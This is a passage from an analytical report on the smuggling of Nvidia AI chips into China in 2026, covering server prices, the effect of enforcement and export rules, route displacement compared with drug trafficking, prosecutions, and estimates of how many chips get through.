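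Renting abroad probably kept Chinese rents near the world level, since a company in Shenzhen that could log in to a data centre in Malaysia had no reason to pay much more at home. The US remote access rule of November 2026 weakened that link. Fang reports that B300 rents inside China rose by nearly 10 percent from mid-November, while Liquid Compute's index fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19, as Asian data centres offered American customers capacity meant for Chinese ones. Chinese rents therefore rose about 18 percent relative to the index (1.10 ÷ 0.93).

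This is probably the clearest evidence that a US measure raised the cost of computing in China, because worldwide demand would have moved both rents in the same direction. But it covers only a few weeks, and the two figures come from different surveys. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia had set its foreign cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers before the rule, so the company's own policy may also have contributed.

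### Why prices rose in 2026

Traders blame enforcement for the higher prices. Sources told Pan and colleagues that prices had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply after the authorities put pressure on the grey market, and they linked the scarcity to the prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations. The timing of the price increases fits this explanation reasonably well. According to Leiphone, servers still cost just over 4 million yuan after the Spring Festival in February, and Caijing's sources remember quotes of 5.5 to 7 million in April.

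The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traces the turning point directly to the arrest on 19 March, which it says sharply reduced the volume of diverted hardware. But it gives no count of servers before and after the arrest. If the price rise is the only evidence that supply fell, it can't also show that a fall in supply caused the rise.

Demand was growing quickly in the same weeks. Morgan Stanley, cited by Pan and colleagues, reported that use of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen in February and March had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Demand also seems the better explanation for why the price roughly doubled again in the summer. Leiphone reported in August that one large company in eastern China was trying to buy perhaps 10,000 or more B300 servers, and had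 told some suppliers to serve it first and to limit sales to a rival. At the US price, 10,000 servers would cost $5.5 billion. A few dozen servers is a big lot in this market, so one customer that large can raise the price for everybody.

The shortage was also worldwide. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly price for a B300 by 56 percent, from about $6.10 before May to $9.50 from 1 October, according to Zhao's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* ("Cloud GPU prices surge"). When it auctioned some of its Blackwell capacity, customers paid 15 to 20 percent more than its highest earlier price. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* ("B200 spot rents up 28 percent in six months") reports that short-term rents for the older B200 rose 28 percent between May and November, but rents on 24-month contracts rose only 14 percent. Customers signing the longer contracts apparently expected the shortage to ease.

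The usual comparison with Nvidia's US list price overstates how much export controls raise chip prices in China, because it ignores a worldwide shortage. Nvidia's US price rose only 10 percent over the period because the company makes customers wait instead of charging whatever they would pay. The Next Web reports a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300 orders. A server in Shenzhen is available immediately, so its price includes an extra amount for avoiding the wait, which an American buyer in a hurry would also have to pay.

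Rents allow a rough estimate of how much of the price increase the worldwide shortage explains. Liquid Compute's index rose by 70 percent in the year to October (7.72 ÷ 4.55). If Chinese server prices had risen in the same proportion, 4 million yuan would have become 6.8 million. The actual quote in October was 17 million, 2.5 times as much. On this estimate, the worldwide shortage could account for 2.8 million of the 13 million yuan increase, and something particular to China must explain the rest. The calculation assumes that server prices rise in proportion to rents, which is only a convenient starting point.

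Tom's Hardware reports that a memory shortage was raising costs throughout the AI hardware trade, and each B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. But the direct cost of memory can't explain much of the price increase in China. Between late 2025 and April, the price of a server rose by about $440,000 in China but only about $50,000 in the US, including any increase due to memory.

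The Chinese government also restricted supply. Washington had approved sales of the H200, which would have given many buyers an alternative to smuggled B300s, but Chinese customs officers were told to block the chips. Months after the approval, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies. In April, Reuters described the delay as a dispute between the two governments over conditions, and its sources said the uncertainty was pushing up B300 prices.

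*China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* (Liu) later reported a plan to let a few large companies buy small numbers of H200s, and *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reported the first tightly controlled shipments of AI chips in September. Smuggled B300 prices kept climbing, and in November *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) still described Beijing as hesitant to buy. Chinese policy is therefore responsible for part of the price that critics and defenders both attribute to American policy.

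The price of servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026, a steeper rise than the B300's. Many of these servers were already in China, so American arrests couldn't add to the cost of delivering them. Their price can only have risen because buyers wanted computing power and couldn't get newer machines. Enforcement may well have contributed to that scarcity, but by cutting off supply rather than raising smugglers' costs.

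Finally, some of the rise may not be real, because nearly every figure in the series is an asking price. Fang reports that resellers in Shenzhen were quoting $3 million for B300 servers while saying that they had none left, so it may not have been possible to buy one at that price. Leiphone knew of at least three or four supposed sales in which the seller had no server. The sellers asked for proof of funds and company documents, apparently to learn what important Chinese companies were buying and where they were installing it. One of Caijing's brokers went to a Shenzhen hotel where owners of B300s were said to be staying. He found 40 or 50 people outside, and everyone he asked was also a broker. When that many brokers offer the same server, the market looks busy even though only one server is for sale.

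The April and June quotes are more reliable, because Reuters and the Financial Times each had several sources and the two prices agree. The September contract is stronger evidence still, because it is a written offer with a delivery date. A cautious reading is that a B300 server cost about two and a half to three times the US price in the autumn for a buyer willing to wait, and that the higher figures apply to the few machines available immediately, if there are any.

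Without export controls, Chinese firms would order from Nvidia and wait like everyone else. Nearly all of the gap between Chinese and American prices therefore depends on the controls, along with Beijing's restrictions on the chips Washington allows to be exported. But the additional enforcement of 2026 didn't necessarily cause the gap to widen, because growing demand would have widened it even if the number of investigators and arrests had stayed the same.

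### Comparison with drug prices

Drug research suggested that more ordinary enforcement would have almost no effect on prices. Using the earlier figures, doubling both the loss rate and the risk of prison should raise the price of a smuggled B300 by 2.6 percent. The price rose by between a third and three quarters from February to April. Even if the Supermicro case explains only a small part of that rise, its effect was larger than the cost model predicts, which suggests that the case removed suppliers rather than just raising their costs.

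That would make it a supply shock, and the size of the price increase is within the range of known shocks. Methamphetamine and Australian heroin roughly tripled in price, and smuggled B300s rose fivefold in a year. But the drug prices jumped and then fell back, while B300 prices were still climbing more than eight months after the March arrest, and most of the rise came after June.

A single shock in March can't easily explain that. A possible profit of more than $2 million per server should have attracted new suppliers, who would have pushed the price down by the autumn. Either entry is much harder than in the drug trade, as the 128-server minimum order suggests, or new investigations in Asia, growing Chinese demand, or both kept adding to the shortage. The price series is consistent with all of these explanations.

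### Price and quantity

These prices don't establish how many servers reach China. A high price means that buyers want more than they can get, but deliveries can rise along with the price. If the price did rise fivefold, the number of servers sold relative to late 2025 depends on how much demand grew and how sensitive buyers are to price. With constant elasticity, it equals the factor by which demand grew, multiplied by 5 raised to the power of the price elasticity of demand.

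| Demand at any given price | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Doubled | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Tripled | 134% | 60% | 27% |

If demand didn't grow, smuggling has fallen by more than half. If demand tripled and buyers care little about price, smugglers now deliver a third more servers than a year ago. Demand could plausibly have tripled, since some Chinese developers' models were processing six times as many tokens, although better software also lets each chip process more of them. The low premiums of 2024 and 2025 are also ambiguous. They might have resulted from a large supply of chips or from weak demand.

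## How smuggling moves to new routes

A smuggler may make a million dollars or more in profit by delivering a B300 server to Shenzhen, so after every arrest, somebody else will want to take over the business. A shortage lasts longer when others take longer to do so.

Displacement means an illegal trade moves instead of shrinking when the authorities act against it. Drug researchers also call it the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Farmers can grow coca in a different country (displacement of place), and smugglers can send the same drug through a different port (route). Smugglers can also change how they buy or hide the drug (method), or a rival can take over the business of imprisoned traffickers (group).

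Displacement can be full or partial. Suppose officers close a route that carried 100 servers a month, and other routes then carry 60 more servers a month. Displacement is 60 percent, and the closure has cut deliveries by 40 servers a month. Even if all 100 reappear, smugglers probably face higher costs or more risk, because otherwise they would already have been using the new routes.

Full displacement is unusual for ordinary crime. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations and a drop in nearby crime about as often. Smuggling is more likely to move because smugglers have buyers waiting.

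### Coca fields and trafficking routes

In the 1990s much of the world's coca growing moved from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia. The UN's estimates, in hectares, show the change:

| Country | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 115,300 | 43,400 |
| Bolivia | 48,600 | 14,600 |
| Colombia | 50,900 | 163,300 |
| Total | 214,800 | 221,300 |

Farmers in Peru and Bolivia gave up about 106,000 hectares of coca in five years, and Colombian farmers planted about 112,000 more. Displacement was complete by area, but the amount of cocaine the crop could yield fell slightly, from about 930 to 880 tons.

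Interdiction was part of the cause. From 1995 Peru's air force, using American intelligence, attacked the small planes that carried half-processed coca to Colombia. Many pilots stopped flying, the price of coca leaf in Peru collapsed, and farmers abandoned their fields. Colombian traffickers then turned to coca grown in Colombia. But a fungus was also killing Peruvian coca, and Bolivia began uprooting its crop in 1998, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the air campaign.

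*Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) uses close mayoral elections to isolate the effect of enforcement. President Felipe Calderón's National Action Party (PAN) led Mexico's campaign against traffickers, and PAN mayors were more likely to help. Dell compared towns where the PAN candidate narrowly won with towns where the candidate narrowly lost, which should otherwise have been much alike. After a narrow win, the chance of a drug-related killing in a given month was about 8 percentage points higher, compared with a sample average of about 6 percent.

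Dell modelled traffickers as taking the cheapest route along Mexico's roads from the producing areas to the US border. In the model, each narrow PAN win made one town costlier to cross, which changed the cheapest route. When the model predicted a new route through a town, the value of the drugs officers seized there rose by nearly a fifth, and killings rose too. This is good evidence that traffic moved, and of roughly where it went, but the seizure data can't show how much the detours reduced total traffic.

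Nicholas Magliocca and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Cocaine Traffickers and Counterdrug Interdiction Forces as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated both sides in Central America. The simulated traffickers choose routes by expected profit after losses and learn from each seizure. The interdiction forces send their limited capacity where they have recently found drugs. The simulated traffic spread much as it does in US government records of cocaine shipments. The real area that US forces have to watch grew from about 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017. But the researchers designed the traffickers to move after a loss, so the match with the shipment records shows only that displacement could explain the spread, and other causes may have contributed.

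An earlier simulation, in RAND's *Sealing the Borders* by Peter Reuter, Gordon Crawford and Jonathan Cave (1988), tested what the US armed forces could add to drug interdiction. The simulated smugglers learned which routes were dangerous and avoided them. The researchers concluded that even a large military effort was unlikely to cut cocaine use by much, partly for this reason and partly because smuggling accounts for so little of cocaine's retail price.

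Suppose smugglers have two equally cheap routes, and officers seize 10 percent of the loads on each. If officers raise the rate on one route to 40 percent, smugglers avoid it, use the other, and still lose 10 percent. Their losses rise only if officers also watch the second route more closely, or if it can't carry the whole trade. So the effect of stricter enforcement on one route depends heavily on how many good alternatives smugglers have. For chips, the best evidence on that comes from prosecutions.

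### The chip cases

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. Some defendants have pleaded guilty and courts have entered some judgments, but a judge excluded key evidence in one case, and much of what follows is still allegation.

In the smaller cases, companies posed as ordinary buyers. Prosecutors say the buyer in Tampa was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that 400 A100 chips allegedly reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025, through Thailand and Malaysia. Officers stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

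According to EconoTimes, the paperwork in the Los Angeles case looked valid when the goods left the United States because shipments to Singapore and Malaysia did not need a licence then. Prosecutors say workers at a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Houston-area company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty.

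One group apparently never delivered anything. Prosecutors accuse Matthew Kelly, Tommy Shad English and Stanley Yi Zheng of inventing Thai buyers for the order of 750 servers that Kozlowskyj described, 600 of which needed a licence for China. A company's compliance checks stopped that purchase, and an attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. This is some of the best evidence that a chip smuggler who loses one source can't always find another, although it covers only one group, and perhaps a clumsy one.

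The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026, federal prosecutors accused Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker, of leading a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. Prosecutors also say that people in the scheme altered serial numbers the night before a Commerce Department inspection that December. They allege that a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, then posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

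Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, under an agreement dated 12 November 2026, and must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A third defendant, former Supermicro Taiwan manager Steven Chang, remains at large in Taiwan. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw did.

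Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in Keelung in August over 130 B300 servers. The defendants include Supermicro employees, but according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Prosecutors say 74 of the 130 servers entered China. If officers intercepted the other 56, the smugglers lost 43 percent, but some of the 56 may never have left Taiwan.

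| Case | Alleged route or method | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Goods declared for Singapore or Malaysia | Shipments from October 2022 to July 2025 | Prosecutors' account |
| Kelly, English and Zheng | Invented buyers in Thailand | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Charges of March 2026 |
| Tampa | Property company as buyer, then Thailand and Malaysia | 400 A100s delivered, two attempts stopped | Prosecutors' account |
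| Houston | False labels applied in a US warehouse | At least $160 million of chips | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner |
| Supermicro | Sham company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Keelung | From Taiwan directly, or through Japan and elsewhere | 130 servers, 74 said to have arrived | Indictment |
| Earthmade | Diverted servers | Over $300 million | Indictment and arrest |

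The Earthmade charges are the most recent U.S. charges in the table and are still only allegations. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* also covers them.

Smuggling schemes seem to have shifted from using fake small businesses to using people inside the manufacturers, which would be displacement from one method to another. But the cases overlap in time, so smugglers may have used these methods at once. Large cases also take longer to investigate and reach court later, which could make methods appear to shift even if they didn't.

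### Companies that rent out chips

Smuggling is harder to prove against a company that rents out computing power, because it has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company run by Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Moon (2026) reports in *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* that Bloomberg found evidence of a network of Chinese companies smuggling the chips, with Huang at its centre.

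*China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (The Hitavada, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation that traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies associated with Alice Huang's family or business associates. It adds that the money helped pay for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish that the Chinese military had used the chips, and Beijing calls related allegations of espionage "pure fabrication". The public case against Megaspeed consists of official suspicion and reporters' documents, which are much weaker evidence than Sun's plea.

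The same newspaper, citing current and former security officials in Asia, the United States and Europe, reports that China's Ministry of State Security set up a working group to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. If the officials are right, smuggling will move to new routes more easily than it would if private profit were the only motive. A state agency can pay for new front companies before they earn anything, and it can help a company that has lost its supplier find a new one.

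### The 2023 forecast

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird tried to predict where large-scale smuggling would go. They judged countries by how easily someone could buy chips there without attracting attention, and how easily the chips could then travel to China. For buying, they gave most weight to local demand, because a large order from a country with few AI companies would look suspicious. Next came weak rule of law, a government friendly to or neutral toward China, and widespread use of Chinese. The ten countries they named were Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines in Southeast Asia, plus Taiwan, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

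The forecast was fairly accurate. Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand account for nearly all the transit points in the prosecutions. Japan, which came up in the Taiwanese case, wasn't on the list. Hong Kong wasn't either, because the study counted it as part of China, as US export law does.

None of the other six countries appears in these cases. Three of them, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, came under the licence requirement that BIS extended two weeks after the forecast. Sellers didn't need a licence to ship to most buyers in the four countries that do appear. Displacement would produce this pattern, because smugglers would prefer countries where sellers didn't need BIS approval. But the Los Angeles shipments allegedly began a year before that rule, and smugglers may have preferred Singapore and Malaysia all along. Prosecutions also reveal only the routes investigators have found.

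Both methods that Grunewald and Aird forecast have also appeared in smuggling cases. The Tampa company resembles the shell companies in their study. The buyer in the Supermicro case resembles the study's large front companies, although prosecutors describe that buyer as a sham and Grunewald and Aird imagined fronts with real customers. They thought it about 80 percent likely that smugglers could get more than 25,000 Nvidia chips a year only by these two methods. They underestimated the role of insiders. They mentioned that an Nvidia employee might take a bribe or overlook warning signs to win a big sale, but in two of the largest cases prosecutors say a manager or co-founder played a central role.

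### Licences for five more countries

Grunewald and Aird also suggested that BIS look into requiring licences for chip exports to the main transit countries. Three years later, the November 2026 rule imposed this requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. All of these were on their list except Brazil, which they had rated a possible but less likely route. The requirement also covers sales within those countries, so a distributor in Singapore now needs a licence to sell a B300 server to a local company.

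Dell's results suggest that smugglers will now try countries outside the requirement. The countries on the 2023 list that remain outside it are India, the Philippines and Taiwan. An unexplained rise in chip exports to any of them during 2027 would be evidence of displacement, though ordinary growth in AI would raise exports there too.

Smugglers might also move their purchases to the United States. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet the exemption's conditions, and a sale inside the United States isn't an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Chinese-owned buyers there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that some of these companies then leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, which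 isn't proof of diversion to China. The exemption also depends on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is based, so a Chinese-owned firm would have to hide its owners to use it. Smugglers would need to do that in the United States, where US investigators have full powers, which may make the move less attractive than it looks.

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas divides chip smuggling into four stages, from the first purchase to transshipment, and identifies 11 tactics that smugglers can combine. Blocking one tactic leaves many combinations available. Harithas therefore recommends certifying distributors to secure the first sale, and requiring exporters to use approved freight companies that report missing shipments.

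### Leaving the chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to avoid the controls lawfully by using chips remotely. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, gives the example of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that breaks no export rule while a customer in Shenzhen uses its chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Remote access is a displacement of method that drug traffickers cannot copy, because drugs must physically reach their users.

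The November rule closed much of this route above its threshold of about 760 H100s. It also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The trade could adapt by splitting chips among smaller sites. A company that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents without a licence would need at least 14 unlinked sites, with no more than 760 at each. This could work for serving an AI model to users, because each request needs only a few chips. It would hamper the training of large models much more, because that usually takes thousands of chips working closely together. If operators respond this way, displacement will be partial.

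Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia's quota had allowed its cloud partners some Chinese customers, but some sellers now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has also reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Malaysia has told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule. A cocaine producer would not turn away customers because a government might object. This caution reduces displacement at no cost to BIS, but it could fade if the agency seems not to be enforcing the rule.

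### Where the unwanted chips went

Within a week of the rule taking effect, sellers were offering thousands of B300 chips that they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, citing CNBC, names one source, Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, who said that the surge came directly from the rule and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. The reports don't name any buyers, so it isn't known whether the chips went to China.

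Sellers have a strong incentive to divert servers to China. A lawful buyer might pay extra for immediate delivery, because new orders take 26 to 40 weeks. At the 24 November rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, a server running round the clock would earn about $250,000 in 26 weeks and $390,000 in 40. Adding the larger figure to the US price of $550,000 makes a server available now worth at most about $940,000 to a lawful buyer, before electricity. Sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million. Even on the more cautious estimate of two and a half to three times the US price, a server would fetch $1.4 million to $1.65 million in China, at least $460,000 more than a lawful buyer would pay.

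The evidence so far suggests that most of the chips went or were offered to other buyers. Sellers who explain their reasons to a marketplace and to reporters are probably looking for lawful customers. The Next Web reports that data centres in Asia were likewise offering their spare capacity in Western Europe and the United States. Rents also fell abroad while they rose in China, which implies that computing power became scarcer for Chinese customers and more plentiful for everyone else.

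But a lawful first sale doesn't show where a server ends up, because the buyer could be a front like the one in the Supermicro case. It's also too early to tell from prices in Shenzhen. The smuggled servers in Caijing's September contract were to arrive in four to eight weeks. On that schedule, servers that left a seller on 25 November would reach China between 23 December and 20 January. A few dozen servers is a large lot in that market, so the arrival of 4,000 chips, or 500 servers, should lower the price noticeably. If the Shenzhen price stays near $3 million through January and demand hasn't jumped, most of the chips probably went elsewhere.

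The rule's full effect will also take longer to appear because the 90-day period for existing suppliers lets many Chinese companies keep using rented chips until 17 February 2027. Those that lose access could turn to smuggled servers, which would be displacement back from renting to smuggling.

### What it costs to move

Some changes are easier for chip smugglers than for drug traffickers. Servers travel as ordinary freight, so a smuggler can switch to another country without new pilots, boats or corrupt officials. Shell companies are also easy to replace. Grunewald and Aird note that investigators can take years to expose one, while smugglers can set up another in days.

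Smugglers could even keep a spare front company ready. A front buys 8,000 chips a year, and four fifths of them go to China in 800 servers. At the study's figure of $2.4 million a year, an idle spare would add $3,000 to the cost of each of those servers, or about half a percent of its US price.

An idle company would have trouble buying chips, though. Nvidia decides which customers get its scarce chips, even when they order through a server maker, and Grunewald and Aird expected it to check those customers carefully. A cocaine smuggler who loses a route can still buy from the same suppliers in Colombia. If a chip smuggler's front company is exposed, the smuggler also loses the order history and personal contacts that got the company its allocation, and perhaps an insider who protected it. Only a few people at Nvidia or Supermicro could protect a front company, and the arrests of 2026 have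 made doing so more dangerous for them.

The bulk of servers also makes it harder to switch routes. At about 150 kilograms each, 500 servers weigh 75 tons. An air freight company can easily carry that, but the load needs a busy cargo airport or port and an importer who could plausibly want it, which rules out fishing villages and dirt airstrips. Smugglers can reduce the bulk by taking servers apart. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips from servers that smugglers had dismantled abroad, though Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it far-fetched.

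Chip smugglers can probably change countries, company names and freight agents almost as fast as investigators find them, but they may need many months to replace a large buyer with good access to Nvidia.

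## How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled AI chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, news reports and trade records. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the computing power in China but only 3 percent of the world's. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket". That could be true of the company's sales and still be misleading about China.

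### Why seizures are a poor measure

Seizures depend on how much smugglers ship as well as on how hard officers look. Suppose traffickers ship 1,000 tons of a drug and officers seize 10 percent, or 100 tons. If officers start catching 20 percent, seizures double to 200 tons and deliveries fall from 900 tons to 800. If traffic doubles instead and officers still catch 10 percent, seizures also double, but deliveries rise to 1,800 tons.

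Cocaine seizures in Europe have probably risen at least partly because traffic has grown. According to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), seizures in Western and Central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, and consumption rose sharply. In 2024 traffickers moved away from the large shipments they had relied on. If officers find small loads less often, seizures could now fall even if traffic doesn't.

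The share of production that officers seize is a better measure, but it is hard to estimate. In 2023 they seized 2,275 tons of cocaine against production of 3,708 tons, or 61 percent, but that figure is too high because seized loads are diluted. If the loads were 60 percent pure on average, to pick an illustrative number, officers seized 1,365 tons of pure cocaine, or 37 percent of production. The share would be 31 percent at 50 percent purity and 43 percent at 70 percent.

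Some of the cocaine seized in 2023 came from the previous year's crop. Production in 2022 was only about 2,770 tons (3,708 ÷ 1.34), and the 1,365 tons would be 49 percent of that. A share of 30 to 50 percent seems plausible, though the production figures are estimates. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the UN attributed the 2023 increase in production partly to "updated yield data", so some of the increase reflects a new estimate of how much cocaine each hectare produces.

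Changes in the share seized can still be informative. In 2023, ThePrint reported a UN finding that seizures had grown faster than production and had contained supply to some extent. Production then rose by a third in one year.

Even this rough calculation isn't possible for AI chips. Illegal production sets an upper limit on the illegal cocaine trade, but Nvidia's output isn't a useful limit on chip smuggling, because nearly all of it goes to lawful buyers. There also seems to be no published total of seized chips.

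### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and from evidence of dealers selling them in China.

For diversion, it listed the allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, mostly from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. It then made these corrections:

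- Some of the chips may never have reached China. In the $2.5 billion Supermicro case, prosecutors specify only $510 million of servers that arrived, so Epoch AI assumed a figure between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where Nvidia could not find 50,000 chips, it assumed anything from none to all of them.
- Allegations can be false or exaggerated, so it cut the total by about a fifth.
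- Investigators and reporters miss some smuggling, so it divided the result by the share they detect, with a median of 25 percent.

The midpoints of these ranges can be used for a rough check. Supermicro accounts for 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed for 55,000, and the other cases for about 30,000 at face value, a total of 191,000. Cutting that by a fifth leaves 153,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives 612,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input from its range, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

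### Counting chips on sale in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Most of its method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips online and reached 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number was between 38 and 150. They also assumed, based on press reports of individual orders, that each distributor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 distributors and 1,560 chips per distributor, which multiply to 117,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised this figure to about 143,000 by assuming that 82 percent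 of chips pass through distributors and that buyers arrange their own smuggling for the rest.

For 2025 it widened the range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because reporters had published less about how many there were. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July, when the United States had blocked the H20 and one reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

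Counting sellers' listings can overstate the number of chips for sale. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. If the other listings had similar stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips. They warn that some listings are probably fake. Several brokers can also offer the same server, as Caijing found in Shenzhen in 2026.

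### Combining the two

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion. But the result, 660,000, is closer to the resale figure because both ranges have a long upper tail. For example, if each method gives 200, 500 or 1,400 with equal probability, each has a median of 500. The average of two independent draws has a median of 800, because a single high draw pulls the average up.

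The geometric mean of 530,000 and 700,000 is about 610,000, so this choice changes the median only slightly. It may matter more for the interval, because averaging narrows the range. That is justified if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. But several smuggling cases appear in both lists, and both methods depend on what journalists have found, so the interval should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

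### Three estimates from much the same evidence

The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips | n/a | n/a |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents, from CNAS | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
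| Epoch AI | 169,000 chips (159,000 H100-equivalents) | 280,000 chips (480,000 H100-equivalents) | 466,000 chips (663,000 H100-equivalents) |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the median of the total. The counts of chips and H100-equivalents differ in 2025 because of the arrival of Nvidia's B200, which ChinaTalk rates at about 2.5 H100s.

The estimates share much of their evidence and method, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI takes its dealer numbers and sales volumes for 2024 from CNAS, and thanks Grunewald, Fist and the ChinaTalk author for their comments. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the reporters' 2024 count of 70 dealers was badly wrong, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

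The estimates are also sensitive to individual news stories. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro indictment.

ChinaTalk also separately calculated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. Both approaches gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing power rented abroad. This agreement gives some support to the total but is little evidence about smuggling, because the total without smuggled chips would be about 2.4 million, still well inside ChinaTalk's 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

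### The share that investigators detect

The 25 percent detection share matters more than any other diversion assumption. The table applies different shares to the 153,000 H100-equivalents left after the earlier corrections. The last column assumes China had 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, based on Epoch AI's statement that 300,000 would be a quarter of that amount.

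| Share detected | Total smuggled, H100-equivalents | Share of computing power in China |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 56% |
| 25% | 612,000 | 34% |
| 80% | 191,000 | 14% |

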